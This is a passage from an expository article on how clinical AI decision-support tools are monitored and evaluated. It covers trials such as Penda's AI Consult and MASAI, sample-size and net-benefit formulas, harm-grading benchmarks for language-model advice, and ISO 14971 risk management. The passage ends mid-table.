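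EU law imposes broader duties on manufacturers. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life, according to a written plan. The AI Act of 2024 adds a similar duty for high-risk AI, which includes much medical software, but that part of the Act will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

Regulations that took effect in Great Britain in 2025 expanded manufacturers' duty to monitor devices after sale. Manufacturers report incidents to the MHRA online, and patients and staff can report them through its Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA acknowledges that both routes are underused and that manufacturers need guidance specific to AI. A manufacturer can be legally required to monitor its software even though no one has settled what level of drift or agreement should prompt it to act.

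### How much software needs monitoring?

Coleman and Pencina argue that special surveillance should cover only AI devices that carry a medium or high risk of harm and are unpredictable, meaning that they may give different outputs for identical inputs. General safety rules for medical devices would cover other AI devices.

Under one proposal, devices that adapt to new data would periodically undergo the manufacturer's original tests again, less often if the results remained stable. Devices that are unpredictable by design would have their errors and safety problems tracked in use, with results pooled across hospitals. The main argument for limiting monitoring is cost, since monitoring everything could slow down useful products and give rich hospitals a further advantage over poor ones.

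Price favours much broader monitoring, because the same software can perform differently in another hospital or a few years later. Price cites research on incidents reported to the FDA, which found that problems with how people used AI devices were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults were. Repeating a laboratory test would not reveal such problems. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* also urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products in use.

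The disagreement is partly about what makes software unpredictable. Under Coleman and Pencina's definition, a fixed formula is predictable because it always gives the same output for the same inputs. But the change of item numbers in Boston would have severely impaired its performance overnight. Repeating the original test would not have exposed the fault, because fixed software always gets the same score on the same data. The repeated test would also contain the same label errors. Coleman and Pencina do allow for extra tests with hospitals' own data, which would be much more informative.

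Price shares their concern about cost, which is well founded. Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to do it and richer ones have little incentive. Manufacturers also leave out information that would help. Price cites a study of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, fewer than a third of which had published results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. A hospital that notices poor performance in older women may therefore have no original figure to compare it with.

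Risk of harm is a better basis than variability of output for deciding where to limit surveillance. Some forms of monitoring need little computing time. The signals that Badea and colleagues tested took about 6 milliseconds or less to calculate after a classifier had processed 200 X-rays. Most of the expense is paying staff to investigate alarms and experts to check labels. A hospital could therefore count missing values and alerts for every recommender it uses, and reserve regular expert review for those whose mistakes could seriously injure someone.

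## Tracking what happens to patients

Monitoring compares a recommender's predictions with later records, but it cannot show how the same patients would have fared without the software. To learn that, researchers need a comparison group whose clinicians work without it, and they must count outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or complications. In GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, Bilal Mateen, who helped lead a trial of language-model advice in Kenya, asked whether such a tool means fewer people return with unresolved symptoms, go to hospital as emergencies or die.

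Comparing outcomes has a major advantage over the tests described so far, because nobody has to establish the right diagnosis or the best treatment for each patient. If a model learned from faulty labels and its advice hurts people, patients in the group with the software will do worse than those without it. A self-fulfilling prophecy can raise AUROC, but it would appear in this comparison as extra deaths.

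### An accurate score that changed nothing

Good accuracy does not guarantee that patients benefit. RISKINDEX, developed at a hospital in Maastricht, uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. In the MARS-ED trial, researchers randomly assigned adults in the emergency department to standard care with or without the score. According to ReachMD, the score's AUROC in the trial was 0.84, yet physicians changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose scores they could see. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups.

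Physicians saw the score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, so it may have come too late or added nothing to what they already knew. They also could not tell from a risk of death what to do about it. Whatever the reason, physicians hardly acted on the score, so a better model would probably not have helped.

An alert that is often wrong may still help patients if it brings a nurse to the bedside sooner and the false alarms do little harm.

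### Better notes, similar recoveries

Final outcomes are things that happen to the patient, such as death, disability or recovery. Intermediate outcomes are measures of care that ought to affect final outcomes, such as the time to the first antibiotic or the share of patients who receive recommended care. Researchers like intermediate outcomes because they are common and quick to measure, but a change in one may not change what happens to the patient.

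Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, measured both. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. As an officer fills in the record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can reject its advice.

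*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. This difference could be due to chance.

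The reviewers judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes. When a detail of the patient's history is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer never asked about it or never wrote it down. Errors in taking the history fell by 32%, more than any other kind of error. Some of this improvement may therefore have been only in the notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that followed patients outside their clinical records. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, meaning that the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed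 emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Went into hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the recorded treatment plan were 71% higher. Treatment failure did not differ significantly.

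The direction of that result depends on a statistical adjustment. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Both groups of officers treated patients at all 16 clinics, but in unequal proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. Within individual clinics, the failure rate was lower with AI Consult at 14 of the 16. Adjusting for the clinic is reasonable, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

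The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. If these patients fared like the rest, only one or two of their treatments failed. But if people who became seriously ill were less likely to answer the phone, the true difference could be less favourable to the tool than the measured one.

### What each study design can correct

Medical recommenders seldom reach a trial. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on a sepsis study, notes that few models go beyond tests on old records and that even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomized trials. Hospitals often have to rely on weaker study designs, each of which leaves some errors uncorrected.

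| Design | Comparison | What it corrects | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Patients assigned by chance | Confounding by indication | Wrongly recorded outcomes; clinicians who treat both groups |
| Cluster trial | Clinicians or clinics assigned by chance | Confounding, and most spillover between groups | Wrongly recorded outcomes; chance differences between a few clinics |
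| Stepped rollout | Wards that start on randomly chosen dates | Lasting differences between wards | Changes over time; wrongly recorded outcomes |
| Before-and-after study | The same hospital in two periods | Lasting differences between hospitals | Any other change in patients, care or recording |
| Registry study | Users and non-users in a large database | Small numbers and short follow-up | Confounding; missing cases |

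Randomization deals with confounding because chance, instead of the patient's condition, decides who gets the software. It does not correct wrongly recorded outcomes. Suppose the records show a complication for a share *a* of the patients who had one, and correctly show none for a share *b* of the rest. If both shares are the same in the two groups, then

recorded difference = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true difference.

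If outcome tracking detects 60% of complications (*a*) and correctly classifies 99% of patients without one (*b*), a true fall in complications from 20% to 15% would appear as a fall from 12.8% to about 9.9%. The error shrinks the measured difference without reversing it, and the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it.

Records are even less reliable for comparing outcomes when the software changes what staff write down. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in each group have a complication, and staff record 60% of complications without the software and 80% with it. The records would show 120 complications without the software and 160 with it, so harmless software would appear to raise the rate by a third. AI Consult did change the notes, so the follow-up calls are especially important in that trial.

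This problem affects counts of deaths less than counts of diagnoses, because hospitals rarely overlook a death and don't need a test threshold to identify one. Deciding the cause of death does require judgment, so death from any cause is the safest measure. Deaths in hospital fall if dying patients go home or to a hospice sooner, so it is better to count all deaths within 90 days, wherever they occur.

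### Randomizing clinicians and wards

A doctor who sees an alert for one patient may look harder for the same illness in the next, even if that patient is in the group without alerts. Researchers reduce this spillover by randomizing whole clinicians, clinics or wards. The price is a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each one adds less new information. The number of patients must rise by a factor of

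1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. The Penda trial planned for about 90 patients per officer and a factor of 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006, yet it raised the number of patients needed by half.

In a stepped rollout, wards get the software in random order until all of them have it. NEJM Clinician describes one in Saudi Arabia, the SCREEN trial, which covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults from 2019 to 2021. The alert followed a simple rule, firing when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Patients on wards with the alert were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Because more wards had the alert in the later months, and the pandemic began partway through, the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the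 date.

A stepped rollout of machine-learning alerts for children showed no clear improvement in timely treatment. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) covers 200,354 visits to four emergency departments and analyzes the 1,331 that involved suspected sepsis and met its criteria. The alerts identified children at high risk of septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. When the alerts were on, 39.0% of the children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected, compared with 38.9% when the alerts were off.

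Staff said the alerts felt valuable, and the departments were still using them six months later. Staff satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that patients benefit. However, the trial could not rule out a large effect on shock itself, because the confidence interval ran from about half to two and a half times the odds. The analysis also included only children with suspected sepsis. If alerts made doctors suspect sepsis more often, the two groups would not be quite alike.

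### Before and after a sepsis alert

Many hospitals switch on a recommender everywhere at once, so they can only compare the results with earlier months. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, made this comparison for COMPOSER, a sepsis alert for nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego. They studied 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

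| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The researchers estimated that 22 more patients survived than would have without the alert. The middle column comes from a statistical model that predicted what would have happened without the alert, based on earlier trends, the season and the patients' other illnesses. The recorded death rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so more than half of the estimated 1.9-point benefit comes from the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the period after the launch ran from December to April, but nobody can check whether it would have happened. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

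Another doubt is that the number of sepsis patients rose by about 11%, from an average of 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day after. As with the updated Epic model, alerts may have prompted some of the suspected infections that count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. If the alert had only added 11% more patients with mild illness, none of whom died, the death rate would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% without saving anyone. However, typical measures of organ failure were the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation, and winter infections may account for the extra cases. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would have avoided the problem, although the effect would have been harder to detect.

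Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. They also did not compare their results with those of a hospital without the alert over the same months.

A study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, at several hospitals found fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study compared patients according to how staff responded, which introduces confounding. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains, patients whose alerts waited longer may have had overstretched teams and might have done worse with or without the software. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that such factors had little effect on how staff responded. Even so, the comparison is stronger evidence for answering alerts quickly than for installing the system.

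Some hospitals use alerts that summon the emergency team automatically, without waiting for a doctor to respond. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of one such alert by Nahass and colleagues. The alert was associated with more visits by the team and fewer deaths among inpatients. This design avoids the difficulty in Maastricht, where doctors saw an accurate score and did nothing. However, an association alone does not rule out the possibility that other changes at the hospital reduced deaths.

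### A large screening trial

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians interpret images or examinations comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest breast screening trial in the review, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

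The early results concerned detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some small cancers would never have caused illness. The position paper says such cancers are unlikely to explain the increase, since most of the extra cancers were invasive.

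A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate could not plausibly be more than 20% higher, and it met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the absolute difference, given in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, was 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

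Sensitivity rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the figure with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra detection alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the rise therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

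Long follow-up usually depends on registries, databases that collect every case of a disease in a region or country, but these also have gaps. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which researchers found that local databases could be missing interval cancers. They added known cases until each screening service's rate of interval cancers matched its rate in a national system. Without that step, some cancers that readers had missed would have counted as correct negative results, making both the software and the radiologists look better than they were.

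Researchers can also use such databases to compare clinics or radiologists who use AI with those who do not. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* made this comparison in Germany's screening programme. Few trials can include as many patients as a large database, but radiologists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and their patients may differ too.

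### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false positive. To detect a change in an outcome from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the bell curve. For a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%, this gives 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1131) / 0.0004, or about 4,700.

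| Change | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 15% to 13% | 4,700 |
| Deaths fall from 15% to 14% | 19,500 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Interval cancers fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 | 590,000 |
| A serious harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. The Penda researchers planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for software that only gives advice. To detect a fall to 1.5%, they would have needed about 16,000 patients per group after allowing for clustering. Their null result therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A trial would need more than a million women to confirm the difference in interval cancers that MASAI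 observed.

Trials miss rare harms for the same reason. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Finding no such harm among 4,693 patients shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,560, by the rule of three in *n* used earlier for test sets. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so harm at that rate would affect more than 200 people a year. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment when they arrived, for whom bad advice might have been most dangerous. The researchers warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

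### Incident reports and recalls

Regulators rely on incident reports from staff, patients and manufacturers to find harms too rare for a trial to detect. One clear report can reveal a fault that averages would not show, such as a dose in the wrong units. The manufacturer may then recall the product, which for software often means correcting it instead of withdrawing it.

In the research that Price cites, problems with how people use AI devices harmed patients more often than technical faults did. Recalls probably reveal little about these problems. A manufacturer can correct a faulty program more easily than it can change a ward where nobody questions the program's advice.

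A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because most reporting depends on someone recognising that the software was involved. If an alert fails to fire and a patient dies of sepsis, the death looks like any other death from sepsis. Clinicians who followed bad advice may also stay silent because they blame themselves or fear that others will. Suppose a recommender harms 20 patients in a year and each harm independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being reported. The chance that none is reported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

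Reports also do not show how often clinicians used a product. Without that information, ten reports about one product and two about another do not show which is safer. A hospital that encourages reporting may also appear more dangerous than one where staff rarely report problems.

Penda's experience shows how much active checking adds. Korom and colleagues found no case in patient safety reports where the tool's advice had actively caused harm. In the later trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts from a nearly identical version and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers can reject unsafe advice, so these 42 alerts did not necessarily harm patients, but no one would have learned of them by waiting for reports.

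### Are trials too slow for software?

Developers may release a new version of a recommender every few months, but a trial can take years. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* that researchers have traditionally used randomized trials to test a single fixed treatment, such as a drug, while AI systems may update themselves after the trial ends.

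The Penda trial shows that studies of patient outcomes can lag behind the tools they evaluate. PATH (2025), the health organisation behind the trial, announced it in March 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, but OpenAI had released more capable models by then. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment. In August 2024, seven months after the study of COMPOSER's effect on deaths, the San Diego hospitals replaced it with a version that includes a language model.

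But enrolling the patients in Kenya took only 12 weeks. Most of the delay came from preparation, analysis and review, which researchers could shorten. Electronic records also make randomization easy, because a hospital can switch a prompt on for some patients or clinicians and off for others. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care* lists a trial that randomly assigned 25,668 emergency patients to four groups with different sepsis prompts. Collecting reliable outcome data is harder. The Penda team screened 17,626 patients while the clinics probably had about 85,000 visits, and its assistants then had to phone each participant at least twice.

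A new version also leaves much of the system unchanged. In the Kenyan trial, officers did not follow the advice at all after 23% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, and a more capable model will not necessarily change that. A trial can therefore still show how clinicians respond to advice, even when its estimate of the benefit is out of date.

Hospitals could test each major update by giving it first to a random half of clinicians. A single comparison would rarely be large enough to detect a change in deaths, but it could reveal a sudden rise in serious errors before everyone had the update. Repeating the tests for known hazards may be enough for small changes, but a change in which patients trigger an alert, or in what the software recommends, justifies a new comparison of outcomes.

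A developer who objects that a new version is too different for last year's trial to apply cannot rely on last year's evidence of safety either.

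## Weighing benefit against risk

Even a good trial does not settle whether a hospital should use a recommender, because most recommenders help some patients and harm others. Someone has to decide whether the help is worth the harm. An error rate is a poor basis for that decision because it only counts mistakes, and risk also depends on how severe each harm would be.

Suppose a program that suggests blood tests makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 patients, all of them unnecessary tests, while a program that suggests insulin doses makes 50, five of them fatal overdoses. The insulin program has a tenth of the error rate but carries far more risk. It could still be worth using if doctors working alone caused 20 fatal overdoses in the same number of patients, but it would be hard to defend if they caused only one.

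### The net benefit formula

Net benefit is a score for yes-or-no treatment decisions that takes account of how harmful each kind of mistake is:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Net benefit is TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients, and *t* is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the cost, and *t* sets the exchange rate.

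The exchange rate follows from the meaning of *t*, the risk at which the expected benefit and harm of treatment are equal. Let *G* be the gain from treating an ill patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. Among patients whose risk is exactly *t*, a share *t* would gain *G* and the rest would suffer *H*, so *tG* = (1 − *t*)*H* and *H*/*G* = *t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one.

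In a made-up example, two models give yes-or-no answers about an illness that 100 of 1,000 patients have.

| | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| False positives | 200 | 90 | 900 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 1% | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.091 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 5% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 10% | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| Net benefit at *t* = 20% | 0.040 | 0.058 | −0.125 |

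At *t* = 10%, model A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.200 × 1/9, or 0.068. Model B's is slightly higher at 0.070, equivalent to finding 70 ill patients in 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily. At *t* = 5%, model A has the higher net benefit. For every 1,000 patients, using model A instead of model B finds ten more ill patients but leads to 110 more unnecessary treatments. Model A is therefore the better choice if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, that is, if *t* is below about 8%.

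Ranking the models by accuracy would put model B ahead, 89% to 79%, whatever the treatment was. At *t* = 1%, where the treatment does very little harm compared with the illness, treating everyone beats using either model, so the hospital needs neither.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug breaks even for people with a 10% risk of a heart attack, because it prevents heart attacks in 1% of them and causes the side effect in 1%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

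Doctors can disagree widely about the right risk threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A common threshold is 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a cancer. Discussions with clinicians in different countries produced thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5.

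Patients also differ in how high their risk must be before they want a procedure. A man with young children may want a prostate biopsy at a risk of 3%, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait until his risk is 15%. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise researchers to agree on a reasonable range of these thresholds before they look at the results, and to recommend a model for general use only if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range. If the range for the made-up illness were 5% to 10%, neither model would qualify. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, uses a range of 5% to 50%. At 5%, a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 50% the two count as equally bad.

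Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and concluded that statistical scores cannot determine whether doctors should use a model. There is no AUROC above which a model becomes useful. Dividing all the predicted risks from their ovarian tumour model by 100 would make every tumour look harmless but leave the AUROC at 0.91. They recommend publishing net benefit, AUROC, a calibration chart and a plot of the predicted risks.

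*Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so doctors could not choose between them on AUROC alone. Vickers and colleagues cite a finding by the same researchers that one model had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

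### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit, like sensitivity, depends on correct labels. Suppose model A finds the same 80 ill patients as model B and ten more, but the records show those ten as healthy because no doctor tested them. Model A's counts become 80 true positives and 210 false positives, while model B's stay at 80 and 90. Model B now appears better at every threshold. A hospital with a threshold of 5% would choose model B and miss the ten patients whom only model A finds.

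The score is also hard to compare between hospitals. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the net benefit of a perfect classifier depends on how common the condition is and is not always 1. With the formula above, a perfect model scores 0.100 at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill and 0.020 at one where 2% are, so a mediocre model at the first hospital can outscore a perfect one at the second.

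Finally, the formula treats all missed cases as equally bad, although one missed patient might have recovered anyway and another might have died. This simplification makes the score easy to calculate and may be good enough for a single decision, such as whether to do a biopsy. It works badly for a language model, which may give a dozen recommendations at once, some vital and some trivial.

### Grading the harm in a language model's advice

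*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded medical advice one recommendation at a time. The study used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that omitting it could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

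In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. Both wrote detailed plans, and they might have scored similarly on a test of medical knowledge.

Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a critical test. A safety evaluation that checks only for dangerous statements would therefore miss most severe errors.

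Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. An omission could count as a severe error only in those cases. If about four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, the model left out a critical action in roughly half of those cases.

The benchmark measures severity much better than likelihood, because the physicians rated how bad the consequences could be, not how often they would occur. These percentages are therefore not rates of injury. The program that graded the answers was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

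The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable at nearby values, which is a sensible reason if the aim is to rank models. But that stability is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a patient might put the figure much higher.

Expert ratings are expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges instead. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five models to score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, including psychological, economic and privacy harm. It classed an answer as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4 out of 1. On three sets of questions, 13.4%, 9.0% and 2.9% of answers were critical.

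The five judges used the scale very differently. One scored social harm at about twice the average, and another scored factual harm at less than half the average. Taking the middle score limits the influence of any one judge, but five different judges might produce a different rate. One judge was the model that had written the answers. The researchers say the relative weights of the seven harms still need testing with clinicians. "Critical" here does not mean a patient would suffer injury.

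### Scores that let good advice cancel bad

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 72 real cases from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. A language model with access to the oncologists' decisions wrote 1,147 scoring criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its total divided by the highest total possible. The best system scored 0.594. Averaged over all systems, scores were highest for stage I cancer (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), where treatment is often harder to plan.

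The negative points penalise bad advice, but the total score doesn't show whether an answer contained any. Suppose a case has three criteria worth +10 each and one worth −10 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that meets all three and recommends the drug scores 20/30, the same as an answer that meets two and recommends nothing dangerous. The oncologists' decisions are also the standard here, so the test cannot show whether a model's advice was better than theirs.

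An oncologist checked ten answers from one of the stronger systems line by line and found 75 errors. Fifteen were wrong or imprecise recommendations, and 12 were missing recommendations. Most of the others were faults in the reasoning or the references, including citations of two documents that do not exist. The review took an average of 95 minutes per case, much longer than a busy doctor could spend checking advice. The oncologist did not grade how much harm each error might do, which Almeida and colleagues leave to future work.

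Safety results can vary considerably depending on who judges them. In *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built FITTER, which writes exercise plans for people who have had cancer or a stroke. A language model compared 400 of its plans with a safety checklist for each person and found no violation in 98.5%. Clinicians reviewed 80 of the plans and gave an average safety score of 80.6%.

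The researchers call the two figures "not directly comparable". The clinicians could answer yes, partly or no, and a "partly" earned half a point. They judged 51 plans safe, 27 partly safe and 2 unsafe. The score would be 64% if only the safe plans counted, and 97.5% if the partly safe plans counted in full.

More importantly, the checklist contained only dangers that FITTER had derived from the structured record, while the clinicians noticed others, such as drug use mentioned in written notes or a heart medicine that would keep the pulse low during exercise. FITTER also corrects its plans against the same checklist before finalizing them. When the researchers removed that step, the share of cancer plans that passed fell from 99% to 62%. The step clearly works, but the 98.5% figure mainly shows that FITTER follows the rules it was built to follow.

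### Managing risk under ISO 14971

Manufacturers have to decide what to do about risks that nobody can measure exactly. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, including software, gives them a procedure:

1. State what the device is for, and list the hazards and the events through which each could injure a patient.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm. If nobody can estimate the probability, record the possible consequences and judge the risk on those.
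3. Compare each risk with limits set in advance.
4. Reduce the risks that are too high, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective measures, and as a last resort by warnings and training.
5. Assess the residual risk, which is what remains after these controls. If it is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, decide whether the medical benefit outweighs it.
6. Assess all the residual risks together, then keep collecting information once the device is in use.

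Suppose a recommender calculates drug doses for children from their weight, and in 1 case in 2,000 someone has entered pounds instead of kilograms. The dose is then 2.2 times the correct one. Taking the weight directly from a digital scale would prevent most of these errors. If the hospital has no such scale, a maximum dose for each age might block 90% of the overdoses, and a pharmacist might catch 80% of the rest. The remaining overdose rate would be 1/2,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 100,000.

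This calculation assumes that the pharmacist checks as carefully as before. A pharmacist who knows about the automatic limit may check less carefully, and one who catches only 30% of the remaining overdoses would let through three and a half times as many as assumed. Many manufacturers list review by a clinician as a control, so the evidence that wrong computer readings sway doctors is directly relevant to their estimates. Controls can also create new hazards, and the standard requires manufacturers to check for them. For example, the age limit might block a correct dose for an unusually heavy child.

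ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers can both follow it faithfully and reach different decisions about the same product. The procedure also depends on accurate inputs. If a manufacturer estimates the probability of a missed diagnosis from test data with faulty labels, its estimate of the residual risk will be wrong however carefully it completes the other steps.

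NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns manufacturers that high performance is not the same as safe performance. Its main example is rare variants of a disease, which a model may never have learned because the dataset contained so few. The guidance recommends including health professionals in identifying hazards, since engineers may not know how a ward works. It also advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on who will monitor the software and to have a fallback in case it fails.

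### Who gains and who bears the risk

A favourable balance of benefit and risk across all patients can hide an unfavourable one for some of them. Model B had a net benefit of 0.070 at a threshold of 10%. Suppose its 1,000 patients belong to two groups, and a measuring device gives wrong readings for many people in the smaller group.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
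| Ill | 80 | 20 |
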